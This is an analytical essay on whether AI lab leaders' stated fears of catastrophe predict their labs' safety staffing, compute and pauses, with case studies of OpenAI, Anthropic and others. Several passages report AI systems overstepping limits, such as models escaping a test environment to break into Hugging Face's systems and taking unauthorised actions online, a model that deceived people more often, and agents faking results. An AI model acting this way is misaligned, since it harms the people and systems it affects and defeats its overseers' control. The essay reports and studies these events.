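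Fudenberg and Koh give the best theoretical reason to think the size of the danger matters. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the danger of running ahead of safety is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because each firm would rather hold back than risk losing all its future profits. At levels in between, the firms may either race or hold back. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models from each other.

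In the model, whether a 25% chance of catastrophe favours racing or restraint can depend on the period it covers, which Amodei has not specified for his estimate. Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. The firms then do better by pacing themselves together once the danger from racing exceeds about 5% a year. A 25% chance of catastrophe is about 3% a year if spread over ten years, which favours racing, but about 6% a year if spread over five, which favours restraint.

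## Can safety spending be measured apart from product work?

Even if fear of catastrophe made a lab more cautious, an outsider would still have to find evidence of that caution in the lab's staffing, research or accounts. Studies of ordinary companies mostly avoid this problem because they measure capital spending, which accounting rules define.

A company that buys a machine it will use for ten years must record it as an asset and spread the cost over those years, but it must charge this month's electricity against this month's profit. Auditors check the accounts, and courts can punish a company that breaks the rules. In 2001 and early 2002, the American telephone company WorldCom recorded about $3.8 billion of running costs as capital spending, and its chief executive later went to prison for fraud.

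No accounting rule defines safety spending. Companies report what they spend on research and development, but that total combines a lab's research on deceptive models with its research on making models better at writing software. Anthropic's legal duty to benefit humanity doesn't define safety spending either. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

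Outsiders have therefore counted what they can see.

### Staff, vacancies and papers

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) makes what she calls "a rough estimate" of the number of people working on safety at AI labs. She concludes that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money that goes into making AI more powerful. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety.

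The count has no stated definition of a safety role. As Mentat points out, the term could cover alignment research (getting models to do what their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), moderation of users and policy work. The average also covers a wide range, from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had only about 170, fewer than OpenAI alone. That difference might reflect OpenAI's priorities or just a broader use of the word "safety" in its job titles.

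Dividing by all staff also makes the share depend on how fast the rest of the company grows. Three days after the column appeared, news broke that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce.

Much of the recent hiring has been in sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the labs' open positions in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Over a year, sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If a lab hires hundreds of people to help customers install its software, the share of its staff working on safety will fall, even if its researchers divide their time as before. Measuring safety staff as a share of research staff avoids this problem, but outsiders rarely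 know how many research staff a lab has.

Denain and Hutcheson report no separate figure for safety roles. Such a figure would be a poor guide to staffing anyway, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, and a team with twenty vacancies may be large and growing or may not exist yet. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and about 50 in research, so five extra advertisements for alignment researchers would raise the safety share of research openings by several percentage points.

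Publications show work that a lab has finished. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, covering all subjects. A Google AI model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The share about safety had fallen steadily at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

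That conclusion depends heavily on where each lab publishes. A commenter on Finke's post pointed out that much of Anthropic's alignment research appears only on a separate website, which the program had not searched. Finke agreed to add it in a second version. The downward trend might also mean only that Anthropic's product teams had started to write more. A blog post on a company's front page also isn't equivalent to a paper in Google DeepMind's index, which includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models.

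Labs also keep most of their capability research secret, which is a harder problem to fix. Suppose a lab has 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes half of its safety projects and one in twenty of the others. That gives 5 safety papers and, on average, 4.5 papers on everything else, so safety makes up 10% of the research but 53% of the publications. If the lab then became more secretive about capabilities, safety's share of its publications would rise further, even though nobody had moved to safety work.

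### What the accounts can show

Spending on compute is hard to divide between safety and product work because the same processors can do both. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", meaning that any part can replace any other, and says it directs this compute among research, model development, customers and internal use.

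Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes that description and uses the company's accounts to calculate how much of the pool serves paying customers. Their share was at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and 73% respectively, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. It includes some safety work, but the calculation doesn't separate it, so a lab that gave 2% of its compute to safety research could report the same totals as one that gave 40%.

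Even the cost of serving customers is hard to separate from safety spending. If a lab runs a filter that checks each customer's request for signs of weapons development, the filter could easily count as part of that cost.

Epoch AI has also broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its categories are compute for research and development, other compute, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it could not isolate even staff costs.

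An outside observer monitoring the processors would have similar trouble. Gan notes that cloud companies can see whether a job is training a model or answering users, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Training a small model to lie, to study how to detect lying, uses processors in much the same way as training one to do algebra.

No measured figure is available, so Gan assumes that a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. The 5% affects the policy advice. The model compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, and the case for taking it from capability research becomes much stronger if the starting safety share is 18% instead of 5%.

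Safety spending also doesn't show how much a lab gave up, which matters more for inferring what its leader believes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026. If the 27% limit applies to that expense, compute for paying customers cost at most $2.4 billion, and each dollar of it brought in at least $6.70 on average. Anthropic says that demand has usually exceeded its capacity, so a safety experiment that displaces paying customers could cost the company several times what appears in its accounts. One that displaces a capability experiment of doubtful value may cost almost nothing extra.

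### Work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell

Much of what AI labs call safety work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Economists call such results joint products, like the wool and mutton a farmer gets from a sheep. No bookkeeping can show which part of the sheep's feed produced the wool, and the same problem arises when separating a lab's safety spending from its product spending.

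Training on human feedback is the clearest case. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the lab trains the first model to produce answers that score well. OpenAI used this method on its language model GPT-3 and published the results in 2022 as research on alignment. Raters preferred answers from a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to answers from the original with 175 billion. The models trained on feedback also followed instructions better, made up facts less often and were easier to use. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. The same spending gave OpenAI better control of its models and a product that millions of people wanted, and there is no correct way to divide it between the two.

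Safeguards against misuse serve both safety and profit, up to a point. Teaching a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon protects the public, and it also protects the lab from lawsuits and scandals. But a model that refuses too much annoys customers who ask harmless questions. A lab whose leader cared only about profit would still build safeguards, until further caution cost more in lost business than it saved. Only safeguards beyond that level would be evidence that the leader feared a catastrophe, and outsiders don't know where that level is.

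Reliability is even closer to ordinary product work. If an AI agent deletes a company's files while tidying a database, the customer sees a defective product. A researcher worried about human extinction may see a small example of a system acting outside its instructions. Both would want the same fix. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus treats alignment mostly as a prosaic matter. If Anthropic's managers see it that way too, they will fund a lot of alignment work because customers want a safe, reliable product.

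Monitoring AI agents while they work protects a lab's business as well as the public. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A lab that hands its research to AI agents needs to know whether they are faking results or damaging its systems, so it would pay for some monitoring even if its leader thought the risk of extinction was zero.

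Safety work can also help sales without changing the product. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus made public in October, states on its cover that the company's legal structure is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A bank choosing a model to handle its customers' records has reason to prefer a supplier with a reputation for care. Research on dangers that no current model poses may strengthen that reputation, so a lab has some commercial reason to fund even that research.

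These overlaps have led some people to doubt whether safety research at labs is worth doing. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers build more capable products. That is plausible, and the example of human feedback supports it. But the overlap alone doesn't show that the research does more harm than good, because the faster progress may add less danger than the research removes.

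The same overlap affected the tests that labs used to show that their models were safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability, and found that many of the safety tests were closely correlated with general ability. A lab could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The result applies to the models and tests of that time, and some of the safety tests did measure something distinct, but it is still a reason not to substitute test scores for missing spending figures.

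Gan's more recent work shows that the overlap matters for regulation too. The model includes thirteen ways safety research might work. In three of them, safety compute also advances capability. A regulator has to fix the division of compute before knowing which of the thirteen is true. In one version of the model, the probability of catastrophe could be 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. Learning whether safety work advances capability would close that gap, because safety work that also improves models delays them less, and the regulator could therefore require more of it without making customers worse off. Learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce the gap.

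### One lab with three safety shares

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers. In this lab, 40 study alignment, 120 build safeguards and 200 do post-training, which turns a model that has learned from huge amounts of text into one that follows instructions and behaves acceptably. The other 640 work on making models more capable. The lab's safety share is 4% if only alignment counts, 16% if safeguards count too, and 36% if post-training is also included. Each figure is accurate under its own definition of safety work, and the largest is nine times the smallest.

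The choice of definition can also change which of two labs appears to care more about safety. A second lab of the same size has 80 people on alignment, 40 on safeguards and 100 on post-training, so its share rises from 8% to 12% to 22% as the definition broadens. It ranks ahead of the first lab on the narrowest definition and behind it on the other two. Someone who wanted to show that a worried leader produces a safer lab could look at the numbers first and then choose the definition that supports that claim.

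Suppose the first lab's business customers complain that strangers can hijack the model by hiding instructions in documents, and the lab moves 60 people from capability research to safeguards. Or suppose instead that the lab's leader becomes much more afraid of catastrophe and moves 40 people from post-training to alignment.

| What counts as safety | At the start | After customers complain | After the leader becomes more worried |
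|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Alignment and safeguards | 16% | 22% | 20% |
| Alignment, safeguards and post-training | 36% | 42% | 36% |

Under the middle definition, the customers' complaints raise the safety share more than the leader's change of mind does. Under the broadest definition, the complaints raise it by 6 points and the change of mind leaves it unchanged. A researcher who used the broadest definition would see a large response to customers and wrongly conclude that the leader's beliefs made no difference.

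Commercial demand for safeguards may well vary with what a lab's leaders say. A leader who talks often about the dangers of AI may attract cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, who then demand more safeguards. The labs with the most worried leaders would then show the highest safety shares even if no leader had ever changed a budget out of fear. Studying more labs would average out random differences in demand, but it would not remove this error.

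### Would a narrower category work?

One option is to count only work with no near-term use in a product, such as research on whether a much more capable model would deceive its developers. This works well in the invented example, where the share of researchers studying alignment stayed at 4% when customers complained and doubled when the leader became afraid. Labs can also define such a category, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it pledged compute specifically to aligning superintelligence.

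One difficulty is that safety research can later become useful to a product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task no customer had requested. Five years later, training on human feedback was part of ChatGPT. A lab that reclassified the method as product work once it became useful would have reported a fall in safety research, even if the same people had continued the same work. The lab could avoid this by classifying each project when it starts and keeping that label. The label would then describe what the lab expected the project to be for, but that may be better evidence of belief.

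The narrow category also leaves out some of the work a frightened leader would fund. Someone who expects AI agents to escape human control within two years may think monitoring is the most urgent work. If the leader of the invented lab moved 50 people from capability research to monitoring for that reason, and the lab counted them with safeguards, the narrow share would stay at 4%. The share would rise with a leader's fear only if the leader thought long-term research was the best response. A lab could try to separate the monitoring that customers need from the monitoring that only a worried leader would want, but it would again face the problem of dividing a sheep's cost between wool and mutton.

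The narrow share is also unstable because it counts so few people. If a team of eight alignment researchers left for a rival, the invented lab's share would fall by a fifth, from 4% to 3.2%, even if its leader had tried hard to keep them. The number of staff in the broader categories would hardly change.

Even so, the narrow share is the best of the three for testing whether beliefs affect spending, because fewer commercial pressures affect it. It is more likely to miss a real response to fear than to show a false one, so a rise in it would be stronger evidence than a lack of change. It is hard to obtain, because staff counts, vacancies, publication lists and published accounts don't reliably separate the work it covers from the rest.

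A lab could supply the figure without settling what safety means if it published the number of people and the amount of compute in each category every year, kept the definitions fixed, and said which work customers had asked for or regulators had required. Two labs' figures might still not be comparable, because one lab could count work as safeguards that another counts as post-training. But a researcher could follow each lab over time, as Gennaioli and colleagues did with firms, and check whether the narrow share rose after its leader became more worried.

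## Have safety allocations followed leaders' stated beliefs?

No AI lab publishes figures on how much it devotes to safety, so the evidence consists of events, such as a pledge, a pause or the closure of a team. An event supports the view that safety allocations follow leaders' beliefs if the leader stated the belief first, the lab then moved staff, compute or time in the expected direction, and a leader who wasn't worried about safety would probably not have done the same.

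### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. The company wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Altman had signed the statement on extinction risk about five weeks earlier.

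Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the share of compute going to safety would have shrunk as its total compute grew, because "secured so far" fixed the amount at its 2023 level. If the total had grown from 100 units to 1,000, the promised 20 units would have been 2% of it.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it.

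OpenAI said it was spreading the work across the company, so the closure alone may make the cut to safety research look larger than it was. OpenAI's refusal of the team's requests for processors is stronger evidence of its priorities, because ChatGPT had made processors scarce and any that went to the team could not serve customers or train the next model.

It is also unclear whose belief the pledge expressed. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and had little influence after Altman returned. If the pledge was mainly Sutskever's project, its failure may reflect his loss of power more than any change in Altman's fears. Either way, a forecast of OpenAI's safety compute based on Altman's signature and his company's promise would have been badly wrong.

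### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI got test results for a different model, Astra, and could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

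OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, in which detectors that need little computing power check a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to halt the activity.

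OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which is the compute used to run models rather than train them. That is a much smaller commitment than the 20% promised in 2023. If the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units of a lab's compute, monitoring would add 6 units, or less than 6% of the new total. But *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring, so the company will bear the cost itself.

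Altman's beliefs may have had little to do with the slowdown. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the incident, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of this rule. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety advisers' recommendations, so the rule did not bind them completely. But weeks after the company's own software had attacked another business, even a leader with no fear of extinction would have had good reason to follow it.

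Some explanations for OpenAI's pause are less flattering. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) describes investors' disappointment with the company, whose operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter. It also mentions online commenters who wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders could hardly tell such a pause from one made for safety, but a lab that only wanted an excuse would not need such expensive monitoring.

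OpenAI was also short of processors. By September it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A pause in training costs less when paying customers can use the processors it frees.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*. The delay was short, and by early September the company was rolling out the model, the first it had rated Critical (Fortune, 2026). Days later, Altman talked with staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs.

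At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. This probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause. However, the model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, and customers would object to those faults too.

That same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI binds itself to such a rule, its future pauses will depend more on test results and less on what Altman believes at the time.

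### Anthropic before and after September 2026

Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025. By June 2026, Anthropic had nevertheless weakened its promise to pause unilaterally at danger thresholds. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

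According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic called for a pause that June, but only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped on the same terms. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. In August, after OpenAI paused training, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Going by their leaders' stated odds, one would have expected Anthropic to pause before OpenAI.

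Amodei changed his position in September. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he cited the speed at which AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He wrote that every frontier lab should act as if the incident had happened to it. On 30 November he published a second essay, and Anthropic's new measures became public:

- Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It moved the start from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).
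- It moved more than 100 staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports.
- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) covers this waiting period.

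Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei could extend the six-week delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The move of 100 staff looks large beside Olson's rough count in March, by which Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 safety staff combined. It is unclear how many of the 100 will study alignment, or for how long. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial". In September he worried that a misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of that period.

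The waiting period shows more directly how much Anthropic will do without other labs. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least initially. Anthropic has adopted a period between a sixth and a quarter as long on its own, though he calls it an experiment and a first small step.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of models before it can no longer stop them. Six waits would then delay disaster by 84 days at most, and probably by less, because the rule lets Anthropic continue capability research with its older models during each wait. The rule also lets it use the new model for safety research from the first day, so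 even a short wait gives safety research a small head start.

Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. Besides his earlier arguments about authoritarian states and AI's benefits, he believes that AI can be built safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. They disagree about whether careful work can make the danger small and about what a lab should do alone. One cannot infer Amodei's answer to either question from his p(doom).

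Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times it has no choice.

Other factors could have contributed to the November measures. Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in July, and Coxon's resignation had drawn wide public attention. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days before the announcement, so it had plenty of cash to cover a delay. But none of this obliged Anthropic to adopt these particular measures, and Amodei had argued two months earlier for slowing down. This case is the best evidence here that a leader's belief changed a safety allocation, although the incidents that changed his mind may also have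 influenced Anthropic through its staff and customers.

### The same promise at two labs

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab and check its safety practices. Amodei made the promise first. Altman followed on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

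OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would assess the company's models and safeguards. One of them will send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, METR, can set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed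 its pilot, perhaps too far to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Altman may have made the promise because Anthropic had. OpenAI connects the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord, which would make government pressure another cause. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it.

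Amodei's essay says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, practices spread between labs, and comparing labs understates how much a leader's beliefs matter. Suppose Amodei's fears raised Anthropic's safety share by 10 percentage points and, through imitation, OpenAI's by 6. His beliefs would have changed both labs, but the gap between them would grow by only 4 points.

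### What the safety grades show about the other labs

Fewer decisions with known dates are public for Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, so people often compare these labs by their grades in the AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition, which uses SpaceXAI's former name, xAI, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers grade each company in each area and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

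| Lab | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |

These grades do not measure the share of resources a lab devotes to safety. A lab can earn credit by publishing a whistleblowing policy, which takes few resources, while one that secretly moved 100 engineers to safety research might earn none. Another indicator measures stated beliefs by recording whether a company's leaders endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident and the slowdowns that followed.

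Changes in rank can also look bigger than they are. Meta overtook xAI, but both had a D in the winter edition. The summer edition also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so not every change in grade reflects a change in a lab's conduct.

Musk's record is the hardest to reconcile with the inference. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he founded xAI the same year. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. The company didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of its safety work may be unpublished. But Olson's count of two or three full-time safety staff also suggests that xAI devotes little to safety.

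Musk has argued that an AI that seeks the truth above all would be safe, so he may not think that a large safety team is the right response. If so, his fear could be sincere, but his stated odds wouldn't predict xAI's safety staffing. Musk has both extra voting power and high stated odds of doom, so the effect of belief should have been easy to see at his company.

Meta's grade rose slightly under the leader who has shown the least concern about catastrophe. The company published a more detailed safety framework and now offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risk. Several labs published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law could explain much of Meta's improvement. The reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

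Hassabis has said he would support a pause, while Google DeepMind's grade stayed at C. The lab extended its safety framework to cover misalignment and the internal use of its models, but weakened its earlier promise to pause. The institute couldn't establish who at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of its executives, so outsiders can't tell whether Hassabis's views affected these decisions.

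Z.ai's grade fell from D to D- although Zhang had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. The company has published no safety framework, and the institute criticises it for leaving its strategy on existential risk to government guidance.

The three labs whose leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk hold the top three places in the index, as expected if leaders' beliefs predict how much labs devote to safety. But these labs also publish a lot about their safety work, which raises a lab's grade. According to the index, reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' conduct, and stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

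### Pressure from governments and incidents

Some model delays result from government intervention rather than a lab's own choice. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model on national security grounds. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI the same month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. A researcher who measured caution only by delays would wrongly attribute the first case to Amodei's caution and the second to Altman's.

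Governments can also influence labs without issuing an order. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the August slowdown to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. A lab's leaders might slow down voluntarily to prevent a law that would slow them down more.

Incidents are harder to separate from beliefs. An incident may frighten the leader into spending more on safety, but it may also frighten customers, staff and officials, who would press any leader to spend more. To separate these effects, a researcher would want to compare two labs that had similar incidents but whose leaders held different beliefs.

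Events in August 2026 allow something close to that comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents in July, and early in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both labs' latest models had taken unauthorised actions online. OpenAI, which had the most serious incident, slowed down that month. Anthropic, whose leader had given the higher odds of disaster, slowed down later. A lab's own incidents predicted the timing better than its leader's stated odds did. But this is a single comparison, and OpenAI also had Astra's test results to consider.

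### Which cases fit

| Case | Strongest rival explanation | Does it fit the inference? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge | Customers and new models needed the processors | Contradicts it |
| OpenAI's August 2026 slowdown | The incident and an existing rule | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's faults would have annoyed customers | Cannot tell |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Anthropic's promise and the White House accord | Cannot tell |
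| Anthropic's weakened pause pledge | Rivals had made no binding promise to pause | Contradicts it |
| Anthropic's November 2026 measures | Incidents and public pressure | Fits |
| xAI's small safety effort | Musk prefers a different approach to safety | Contradicts it |
| Meta's improved grade | Legal deadlines | Cannot tell |
| Google DeepMind's unchanged grade | Google's executives make the main decisions | Cannot tell |

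A tally of these verdicts would be misleading, because labs choose much of what the public hears. A leader who quietly moved fifty researchers into or out of alignment would not appear in the table. The public learned how little compute the superalignment team had received only because people who knew the team talked to a reporter.

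## What can so few labs show, and how much weight should beliefs get?

Even if every AI lab opened its records, a researcher would have very few labs to compare. The natural way to compare them is to calculate the correlation between how worried each lab's leader is about catastrophe and the share of its resources the lab gives to safety. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together.

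### How strong a pattern five labs would have to show

Small groups often show strong correlations by chance. So researchers usually call a correlation statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The thresholds below come from *Appendix D*, a textbook table.

| Number of labs | Smallest significant correlation |
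|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.878 |
| 7 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.632 |

With only the five main American labs, the correlation between executives' beliefs and how much labs devote to safety would have to exceed 0.878 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Adding DeepSeek and Z.ai would lower the threshold only to 0.754. The relation is much weaker among ordinary firms, where finance chiefs' forecasts explained 4.3% of the variation in individual firms' actual investment growth, a correlation of about 0.2.

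If the true correlation among AI labs were somewhat stronger, at 0.3, a study of five labs would find a statistically significant result about 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no correlation. With ten labs, the chance would be about 13%. Researchers usually plan a study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which for a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 firms.

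A study of five labs that found no correlation would therefore provide almost no evidence that beliefs don't matter. A five-lab study that found a correlation of 0.6 would provide little more evidence that they do, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, would run from −0.60 to 0.97.

These figures also assume that the researcher can place leaders on a fine scale of worry, but their public remarks only allow rough groups. If four of the five American leaders count as worried and Zuckerberg does not, the strongest possible support for the prediction is Meta having the lowest safety share. Chance alone would put Meta last one time in five, so comparing only the order of the labs could never produce a result that meets the 5% threshold.

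### Why a significant result would exaggerate

In a study of five labs, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is above 0.878 or below -0.878. If the true correlation is 0.3, any significant positive estimate would therefore be at least 2.9 times the true value. About 12% of the significant results would be negative, wrongly suggesting that labs with more worried leaders devote less to safety.

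*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) illustrates the problem with a study of nearly 3,000 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, was 3.3 percentage points, so only a difference of about 6.5 points or more could be statistically significant. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference was well under one point. Even if it were a full point, significant results from such a study would overstate it about eightfold on average, and 19% of them would be in the wrong direction.

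Randomised trials can have the same fault. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median trial in its sample had a 13% chance of detecting the true effect, and that a significant result from such a trial would overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9. With five labs, the exaggeration stays near threefold only because a correlation cannot exceed 1, a limit that does not apply to an estimate in dollars. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin in which a significant result from a study with a 6% chance of detecting an effect exaggerates it nearly tenfold.

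In *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) criticises these calculations and notes that Gelman has described their value as rhetorical and said he wouldn't use the method in practice. The objection has some merit, because the size of the exaggeration depends on a guess about the true effect. But with five labs the guess hardly matters, because every significant positive result is too high unless the true correlation is above 0.878.

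### A reliable average can still give a poor forecast

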